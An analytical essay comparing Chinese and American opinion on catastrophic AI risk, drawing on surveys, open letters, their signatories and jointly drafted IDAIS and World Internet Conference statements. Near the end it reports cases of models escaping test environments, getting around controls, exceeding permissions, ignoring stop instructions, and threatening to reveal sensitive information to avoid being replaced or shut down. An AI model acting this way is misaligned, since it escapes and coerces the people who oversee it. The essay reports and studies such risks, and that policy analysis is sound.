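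Four-fifths of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.49% disagreed. But 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Only 35.16% supported halting the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, while 43.29% opposed it.

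When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. 17.32% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. But when they ranked different risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. In the overall ranking, it came third, just behind misinformation.

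Corvino and Li warn that respondents may have given answers they thought acceptable to the authorities. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. On the most political questions, those about regulation and cooperation with the United States, the majority answers matched government preferences. The students may still have been sincere, since between 55% and 82% of Americans also supported regulating AI in polls cited in the study. The students also named surveillance as the leading danger, which suggests that they were not avoiding every sensitive subject.

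### Why 68% can see a risk that others rank last

A yes-or-no question about existential risk shows whether respondents think the danger exists, a probability question shows how large they think it is, and a ranking shows only whether they think it is greater than other dangers. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, climate change 8%, a pandemic 7%, a natural disaster 6% and AI 5% would say that AI poses an existential risk but rank it last. That 5% is also the median answer among North American respondents in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

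American polls show how much answers within a single country depend on the type of question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adult citizens, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults. Both weighted their results to represent the population.

| Question about AI causing human extinction | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about it? | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
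| How likely is it, with no deadline? | 44% at least somewhat likely | YouGov |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Which cause of extinction is the most likely? | 4% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |

A reader who saw only one row might conclude that nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI (the top row) or that hardly anyone did (the bottom row). YouGov also found that slightly more people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending for any reason (43%). The 2023 international survey had a similar inconsistency, where naming a cause also raised the answers.

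Question type explains the students' ranking better than it explains why only 17% of them agreed that AI could threaten humanity. The Strong AI survey also asked whether there was a threat, and far more of its respondents said yes. Several differences in wording could have contributed. Zeng and Sun asked about Strong AI, so respondents could judge its danger as if it already existed. The students were asked about AI in general, and only half of them agreed that it would ever be more intelligent than humans. Even if everyone who saw a threat came from that half, they would make up about 35% of it, well short of the 68% in the Strong AI survey.

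The students could also choose a neutral answer, and 18.97% were neutral or uncertain. The published question was how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but the results report how many agreed or disagreed that it could. A student who thought the threat real but remote might have disagreed. The rest of the gap could come from the three years between the surveys or from the different people who answered. The two figures therefore do not show that Chinese concern fell from 68% to 17%.

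### Comparisons with the American public

Corvino and Li set their results beside American polls and conclude that elite Chinese students worry less about existential risk than people in the United States and Europe. The answers on a pause seem to fit:

| Survey | Who answered | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 57–61% | 19–22% |
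| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 51% | 25% |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, April 2023 | 566 volunteers in China | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |

YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings, including one that quoted critics of the pause letter, and support barely differed between them. But none of the wordings offered the option that a pause would be ineffective, which drew 30% of the Chinese answers in 2023, so Americans who thought this had to choose between supporting, opposing and being unsure. The students answered a year after the letter, when it was no longer news.

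On other questions, the students and American adults answered similarly. Like the students, Rethink Priorities' respondents ranked AI last among specific causes of extinction. In their daily lives, 31.2% of the students worried about AI's effects, compared with 28% of Americans who worried at least a fair amount. Corvino and Li copied that question from the American poll, which makes it one of their better comparisons. Their conclusion about existential risk rests mainly on comparing the 17% of students who saw a threat with the 44% of Americans who told YouGov that extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely, but the two surveys offered different sets of answers.

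A larger problem is that the samples come from different parts of society. The American polls estimate what all adults think, while the Chinese surveys reached elite students and volunteers who were unusually familiar with AI. In the 2023 pause survey, 85% of respondents had used or tried products based on large models. Specialists and the public can differ sharply even when they share a nationality. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the AI researchers they surveyed around the world thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. British researchers' views were similar to those of researchers elsewhere.

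Comparing Chinese engineers with American adults would therefore probably make China look more optimistic even if engineers in both countries held identical views. Pooling the two kinds of sample within one country would not solve the problem, because the result would depend on how many engineers answered. Chinese large-model practitioners should be compared with Americans who do the same work, and Tsinghua students with students at similarly selective American universities.

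Polls of the general public in both countries avoid this mismatch, and some show a wide gap in opinion. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The essay argues that such questions can't separate enthusiasm from the fear of being left behind. It suggests that many Chinese people learned after the mass layoffs of the 1990s to treat technological change as something they had to accept, so they might call AI beneficial and still dread it.

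Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI, gave other reasons for caution in *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, a 2021 issue of the newsletter *ChinAI*. In a 2019 global poll, only 9% of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm, but about 20% answered "don't know", far more than in the United States. Ding also cites a poll in which 77% of Americans were positive about AI's effect on work and life over the next ten years. Rethink Priorities cites a 2023 poll in which 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, but that poll described AI as computers that can "think for themselves" and let people answer that good and harm would be equal. The size of a gap between countries could therefore vary greatly depending on which American figure is used.

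### The lack of recent expert surveys

Searches in Chinese and English turned up no survey of AI researchers in China from 2025 or 2026. Recent Chinese work has concentrated on the public. For example, *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("An analysis of Chinese citizens' knowledge of and attitudes to AI"; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a national survey of scientific literacy. The nearest substitute is the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which gives no separate results for China. Nobody seems to have measured how Chinese researchers' views have changed as AI agents have taken over much programming work and begun to prove major theorems.

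*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that interviewees familiar with Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were focused on applications and making money. The study calls its international comparisons speculative because it had so little data. Several interviewees from Germany and Britain expressed similar doubts, and one contrasted them with the mindset of Silicon Valley. American researchers outside California may therefore be closer to their Chinese colleagues on this question than the most prominent American voices are.

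## Open letters and the Chinese scientists who signed them

Unlike surveys, open letters name the people who hold an opinion, but they don't show how many others share it. Since 2023, scientists working in China have signed three widely reported letters warning of catastrophic AI risk. Almost all the signers of a fourth letter, in 2026, were employees of American companies.

### What the signers agreed to

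Zeng Yi's group asked in its survey about the pause proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on all labs to pause publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm. Someone who feared extinction could have refused to sign because they disagreed with just one of these demands.

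Two months later, another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers didn't have to support a pause or any particular law. They didn't have to say how likely extinction was either, so someone who put it at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%. The centre said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously.

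The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), places the statement between the two earlier texts because it calls for a policy but would not restrict ordinary AI development.

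Mowshowitz also describes a dispute about whether anyone should sign a call for a prohibition without knowing how it would work. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected that research could hardly continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. He also feared that enforcing the ban worldwide would require a global body with too much power. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, replied that campaigners had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

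In July, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most comparable letter of that year. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. As Zhang Jing (2026) explained to Chinese readers in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, the signers didn't explicitly ask anyone to slow down or pause, but wanted that option to exist in case people needed it.

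### Who signed

The extinction statement allows the fullest count because its list is fairly short and gives nearly everyone's employer. In October 2024 it had about 690 names. About 330 signatories had American employers, including roughly 180 at universities and 110 at companies. Another 60 or so worked for Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London.

Only eight signers appear to have worked in mainland China. Five were academics:

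- Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua University
- Zhan Xianyuan, Tsinghua University
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhang Jianyi, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Cai Hengjin, Wuhan University

The other three were Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI; Qin Hongwei, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime; and Alvin Wang Graylin, then China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. A ninth person, Zhang Hongyi, worked for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, but the list doesn't include Zhang's location.

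The Future of Life Institute publishes the total number of signatories for each of its two letters, but not totals by country. For those letters, the "at least" figures below count only signatories whom the institute or other publications have named.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
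| All signatures | 31,810 | about 690 | 71,390 | 1,171 |
| Academics in mainland China | at least 1 | 5 | at least 2 | none known |
| Others in mainland China | not known | 3 | at least 1 | none known |
| Academics in the US | not known | about 180 | not known | company staff only |
| Staff of US companies, without Google DeepMind | not known | about 110 | not known | at least 925 |
| Google DeepMind staff | not known | about 60 | at least 5 | counted under Google |
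| Heads of major Chinese AI developers | not known | 0 | 1 | none known |
| Heads of major US-owned AI developers | not known | 3 | 0 | at least 1 |

The large signature totals don't help much in comparing experts' views, because the public could sign too. The 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement include 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another of the institute's pages gives a total of 134,015.

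*Pacing the Frontier* is a better guide to opinion inside American companies. A copy of its list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. At most 18 worked for any other company, Chinese or Western. The letter is addressed to the US government, so the near-absence of Chinese companies is unsurprising.

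None of these lists gives birthplaces, so they don't show how many signers were Chinese-born researchers living abroad. Counting Chinese surnames would wrongly include people born in the United States, Taiwan or Singapore. But some signers clearly have ties to both countries. Dawn Song earned her first degree at Tsinghua, signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley, and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also studied at Tsinghua and signed the 2026 letter. Their signatures are evidence of what people in American AI companies think, though the international surveys would have grouped both researchers with Asia.

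### A small group of prominent names

The four letters have ten known signers in mainland China, excluding Zhang Hongyi. They are the people named above and two others who signed the superintelligence statement. Press coverage usually concentrates on Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao. Zeng signed both 2023 texts, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the extinction statement and, as Asia Business Daily reported in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, the superintelligence statement. Yao also signed the superintelligence statement. Because some people signed more than one letter, adding up the Chinese signatures would count them twice and make concern look more widespread than the names show.

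These three people still matter because of their unusual standing. Yao and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the technology company Baidu before moving to Tsinghua. They are unlikely to have signed without understanding the subject, and two of them have given similar warnings elsewhere. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In 2025, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people and called for attention to existential risks. Their signatures are good evidence that some of China's scientific leaders are concerned about extinction, but they don't show how widely other scientists share that concern.

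### Company leaders

Company leaders in the two countries signed different texts. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but no head of a major Chinese AI developer did. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing AI developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), among the signers of a new statement in 2025. The three executives who signed in 2023 did not sign the new one.

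The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight developers for signatures:

| Developer | Who had signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 staff, no leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 5 staff, no leaders |
| OpenAI | 4 staff, no leaders |
| Meta | nobody |
| xAI | nobody |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | its chief executive |
| DeepSeek | nobody |
| Alibaba Cloud | nobody |

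Whether someone signs a statement depends heavily on what it asks for, so the signatures don't show that American executives had stopped worrying about AI or that Chinese ones had started. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The statement between them asked for a ban on something that many leading AI companies were openly trying to build, so their executives would have been opposing their own plans by signing it. Ball, who had publicly attacked that statement, had joined OpenAI by July 2026 and also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

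Zhang Peng's signature is harder to interpret. Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If Zhang shares that view, he might have thought that supporting the ban would do Zhipu little harm. He may also have been sincerely worried and hoped that a ban would bind every competitor at once. We can't tell his motives from the signature alone. Since only one of the three Chinese developers had a known signer, it is also weak evidence of what Chinese chief executives in general believe.

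### How Zeng Yi made the case in China

In February 2026, Zeng discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026) and introduced the interview as a response to the call for a prohibition.

Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses, but said superintelligence would be more like a living entity, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people might not understand. People hope it would be "super-altruistic", but nobody can rule out the opposite. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic because its abilities would amplify the error. This argument is compatible with enthusiasm for the AI products that Chinese companies sell today.

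Zeng also argued that existing safety methods would not be enough. Developers can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, would probably fail for superintelligence. Zeng wanted such a system to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than depend only on rules imposed from outside.

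Zeng made the political case in the language of Chinese diplomacy. Zeng said that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require global cooperation, and that countries with advanced AI therefore had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Zeng also praised the UN's new scientific panel on AI and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, and said China's approach coordinated development with safety. This made caution sound like existing Chinese policy, whereas an American campaign for a ban might have sounded like an attempt to hold China back.

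In the excerpts China Daily published, Zeng argues more clearly for slowing down than for the prohibition itself. Zeng never sets out the statement's two conditions for lifting a ban and doesn't mention the one that requires public support, though the parts China Daily left out may have covered them. The interview shows that Chinese state media will publish a detailed warning about superintelligence, but not whether the editors agreed with it. China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

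### Why there are so few Chinese names

Many Chinese researchers may have chosen not to sign because they thought the danger was small, but others probably never received an invitation. The Future of Life Institute offered its pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) found that Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan were the only Chinese researchers among the more than 370 people who had signed the extinction statement at its launch. Zhan worked at the Tsinghua institute that Zhang headed, which is what one would expect if signatures spread through personal contacts.

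Language alone is unlikely to explain the shortage. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was also in English, but it had about one respondent working in China for every three in the United States, compared with one for every 36 among academics who signed the extinction statement. The comparison is rough because the statement's academics included philosophers, physicists and doctors. Recruitment also differed, as the survey team invited researchers directly instead of relying on an American campaign group's contacts.

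News of these campaigns reaches China, as the quick response to Zeng's questionnaire about the pause letter showed. In October 2026, the Chinese portal NetEase carried *400名科学家联名要求AI“断网”* (2026), a story about 400 scientists demanding that AI be disconnected from the internet. But scientists who know about a letter may not have been asked by a colleague to sign it, and joining a campaign is riskier than reading about it.

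A Chinese academic might hesitate to sign a foreign statement, whatever its text said, because appearing beside some of the other signatories could be politically awkward. The extinction statement lists Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, near the top. The superintelligence statement's best-known American supporters include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

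It is unclear how much Chinese scientists risk by signing these letters. No published account seems to describe one suffering for it. Yao and Zeng still hold prominent positions, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* publicises its professors' support for a jointly drafted text. But famous scientists may be safer than others, and an institution may welcome a text that its own experts helped write while disliking a petition from abroad. Zhan signed the extinction statement as an assistant professor, so junior academics could sign, at least when their dean had too.

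People in the United States also have reasons to keep their names private. In akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though senior figures at their companies had signed publicly. Some of the anonymous signers would probably not have signed if the organisers had required names. The extinction statement's public list contains no anonymous entries. An anonymous option might have drawn more Chinese signatures, but nobody has tested this.

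Chinese companies can also make safety commitments within China. In a conversation with the American senator Bernie Sanders, published by Tsinghua University, the policy scholar Xue Lan said that leading Chinese AI companies had signed updated voluntary commitments at a Shanghai conference in 2025. An executive who has promised safe practices at home may still see little reason to endorse a warning about extinction, especially at the request of a foreign organisation.

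The signatories of the extinction statement do not include Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen or Zhang Bo, all of whom have spoken publicly about AI's dangers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the three as among the most vocal on safety. At the time of that article, Huang headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both state-backed. Yao is not on the list either, but later in 2023 he signed the first joint statement of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft texts together.

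## Texts drafted jointly by Chinese and Western experts

A jointly drafted statement is better evidence of agreement than signatures on someone else's open letter, because the drafters can object to a sentence until the others reword or drop it, rather than only choosing whether to sign. If a warning about extinction remains after that process and people from both countries sign the result, they have probably read it closely and can accept all of it.

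But drafting together also encourages vagueness. If one person thinks a catastrophe is probable and another thinks it is barely possible, both can sign a statement that it "may" happen, and readers can't tell that they disagreed. Their agreement could then be merely verbal, in Chalmers's sense. The finished text also doesn't show who proposed or resisted which words.

### Five statements from scientists

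The longest series of joint texts comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first meeting near Oxford in 2023. Participants have met four more times, and each meeting has produced a statement. The counts below are based on the signatories and affiliations listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

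| Meeting | Signers | Based in mainland China | Based in the US | What the statement says about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | at least 6 | Existential risk "in the coming decades" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | at least 4 | Catastrophic or existential risks "within our lifetimes" |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | at least 6 | AI surpassing human intelligence likely "in the coming decades" |
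| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | at least 6 | Some systems already undermine their creators' control |
| London, April 2026 | not known | not known | not known | Some state-level cyberattack abilities reach weak groups "within the next year" |

(The list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* has one more name each for Oxford and Beijing, and two more for Venice: Zhang Ya-Qin and Dawn Song.)

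The Oxford statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), already called for governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line. It also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In Beijing, the signers wrote that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They attributed these risks to both misuse and loss of control. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) then set out five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

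- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice participants asked for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers, and possibly by other states. They didn't use the word "existential", but warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The Shanghai statement mentioned existential risk again. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future,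 while the Shanghai signers said that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

The London statement is mostly about people using AI to attack others. It appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signers called AI-enabled cyberattacks an imminent threat and said biological misuse would soon follow. They mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

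This change of emphasis doesn't show that the scientists had become less worried about losing control, because the organisers gave the meetings different subjects: AGI in Beijing and Venice, deception in Shanghai, and AI-enabled attacks in London. The statements are a good record of what participants could agree on about each subject, but weak evidence of how they would have ranked the subjects.

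### What the red lines leave open

The red lines are more specific than a general warning, but several depend on words that are open to interpretation, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". Two people could both oppose AI systems that unduly increase their own power, yet disagree about which systems do so.

The line on self-improvement leaves even more room for interpretation, because it allows an AI system to improve itself if people approve and assist. Zhang Peng, whose company Zhipu reportedly wants a "fully self-training" model, signed it in 2024. If Zhipu's engineers start and supervise the training, Zhang could say the company is respecting the line. Another signer might have supported the same line to stop that kind of project.

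In Beijing, Zhang signed a text about existential risk more than a year before he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so his support for that call was not a sudden change of position.

The Beijing signers wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Only two years later, the London signers said that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They proposed testing such models before release, delaying wider access where necessary, and giving trusted defenders access first. The two positions are compatible, because a system can help an attacker without being able to carry out an attack alone. But in their proposals, the London signers accepted that models with dangerous abilities will exist and concentrated on who can use them.

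### Differences between versions

Even a jointly approved text can differ between languages. In the English version, the Oxford signers believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades. The Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will." The Chinese wording is more definite that the danger will exist, but it doesn't predict extinction, since a risk is only a possibility.

In the English original of the London text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks more like a translation error than a disagreement between delegations, especially as the Chinese figure is lower for money but higher for lives. It suggests that the signers did not compare every phrase in both languages.

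There are also two English versions of the Venice statement. The one quoted above says that funds for independent safety research should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the magazine Noema, gives the target as a third. The versions also differ on the evidence developers must provide: one requires a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that a system is safe, while the other requires developers to show that it has a low probability of causing harm. It is therefore risky to base a comparison of national views on a single word in any of these texts.

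### Longer texts with named contributors

A longer joint text, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and four people then working in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that unchecked development could end in mass death and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Like the Oxford signers, they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

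The paper is strong evidence of what these four Chinese scholars believe, because co-authors of a scientific paper endorse its argument as well as its conclusion. But all four have also signed at least one IDAIS statement, so the paper gives fuller evidence of their concern without adding to the number of Chinese experts known to be concerned.

China's participation in the International AI Safety Report 2026 is weaker evidence of agreement, because the adviser its government nominated could only comment on drafts. Bengio, who chairs the report, and its writers decided its content. Participating shows that the Chinese government considered the report worth joining and that a Chinese expert had a chance to object.

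### The World Internet Conference report

The most recent joint text is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of a Chinese government conference. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge and had signed the Shanghai statement.

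The report sorts the risks of frontier AI into five groups, excluding military uses. It defines "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" as those with widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. These risks mainly involve loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The definition doesn't separate recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones.

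| Risk group | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing rapidly | Substantial harm, still rising |
| Information integrity | False content spreading, hard to detect | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More use in high-risk settings | Increasing harm, potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited harm so far, accumulating |
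| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert assessments | Harms emerging, potentially severe |

The writers consider the first three groups the most pressing. They say the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood and its likelihood is uncertain, but they want governments and companies to prepare for one.

They reached this ordering by comparing three kinds of published evidence: safety tests of AI models, records of incidents, and assessments by experts and institutions. They describe no vote, scoring system or numerical threshold. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues had the members of their 2025 expert panel assign probabilities to levels of harm.

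The incident records come from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It collected about 2,700 media reports of AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The writers caution that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents, because media coverage and collection methods also change.

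This kind of evidence is easier to find for risks that are already causing harm, because a database can include thousands of fraud cases but not a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Someone who thought loss of control was the greatest danger would still find more evidence of fraud, so the ordering doesn't show that the writers think catastrophe is unlikely.

The paper's advice on priorities supports this reading. It recommends judging each situation by its urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it could spread and how much time remains to intervene. The severity of the consequences depends on how many people could suffer, for how long, and whether the damage is reversible.

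| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |
| More urgent | Rapid response | Safeguards before deployment |

Under this scheme, a wave of voice-cloning fraud calls for a rapid response, while a model that might help someone cause mass casualties calls for tests and safeguards before release. The scheme doesn't assign each of the five risk groups a fixed place, and the same risk can move within it as AI improves.

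The report recommends caution in researching, developing and using systems that could lead to superintelligence until people have established that these systems are adequately safe and controllable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is similar, but it calls for a prohibition rather than caution and requires public support. The report also sets a lower bar for superintelligence, since a system could qualify by merely matching the best humans across important fields.

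Much of the evidence on loss of control comes from American companies. The report cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and affected real systems. An OpenAI model had got around its controls, while Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments. The report also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models in a fictional company threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. It adds tests by Zeng's own institute, in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored human instructions to stop. On this subject, at least, Chinese writers and American developers are looking at much of the same evidence, which should make purely empirical disagreements easier to resolve.

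### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The World Internet Conference writers group risks mainly by their effects, while Bengio and colleagues group them mainly by their source. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the International AI Safety Report's categories as misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for catastrophe.

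| Risk | International AI Safety Report | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Misuse | Misuse and crime |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Misuse | Misuse and crime, or catastrophic and existential |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Catastrophic and existential |
| Effects on employment | Systemic risks | Social cognition and structure |

In the World Internet Conference ordering, an engineered pandemic could belong to either the misuse group or the catastrophic group, because the first includes access to dangerous knowledge and the second includes the spread of dangerous capabilities. Ranking misuse above catastrophe therefore does not mean ranking fraud above engineered pandemics.

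Bengio and colleagues don't rank their categories, but they too distinguish harms AI is already causing from risks that have not yet materialised, among which they include loss of control. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause it, though relevant abilities were improving. Nine months later, after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the World Internet Conference report described harms in its catastrophic group as "emerging". The later date could explain the stronger wording.

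Both reports treat fraud and cyberattacks as current problems and loss of control as an uncertain but potentially very severe risk. This gives little support to the idea that Chinese experts care about present harms while Western experts care about distant catastrophes. However, the World Internet Conference report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, which explains some of the similarity.

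### Whom the drafters represent

The first four IDAIS statements carry 43 signatures from 25 people based in mainland China. Only ten mainland signers of the American open letters are known, and 20 of the 25 are not among them. These 20 include Huang Tiejun, who did not sign the extinction statement, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Many Chinese experts who didn't sign the American letters were therefore willing to sign a warning about catastrophic risk that they or close colleagues had helped to write. This supports the explanation that Chinese experts, at least senior ones, didn't sign the letters because they weren't invited or weren't politically comfortable doing so.

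Chinese companies also took a larger part in IDAIS than in the letters. Zhang Peng and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed statements, as did ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun. On the American side, the first four signatory lists include Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and none of the chief executives who signed the extinction statement.

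"Western" is again a poor substitute for "American", because several of the Beijing signers, including Bengio and Hinton, worked in neither China nor the United States. Signers based in mainland China also outnumbered those based in the United States by about three to one. The statements are therefore much better evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree than that Chinese and American scientists generally do.

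The World Internet Conference report has even less American involvement. All 11 members of its writing group belong to Chinese institutions or to the conference itself, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is not among them. The other contributors come from dozens of organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and several European universities, but no American university or AI developer. They supplied content or comments but did not sign the conclusions, which the report attributes to the writing group alone. Xue Lan's listing as a contributor is therefore weaker evidence of his views than his signatures on the IDAIS statements.

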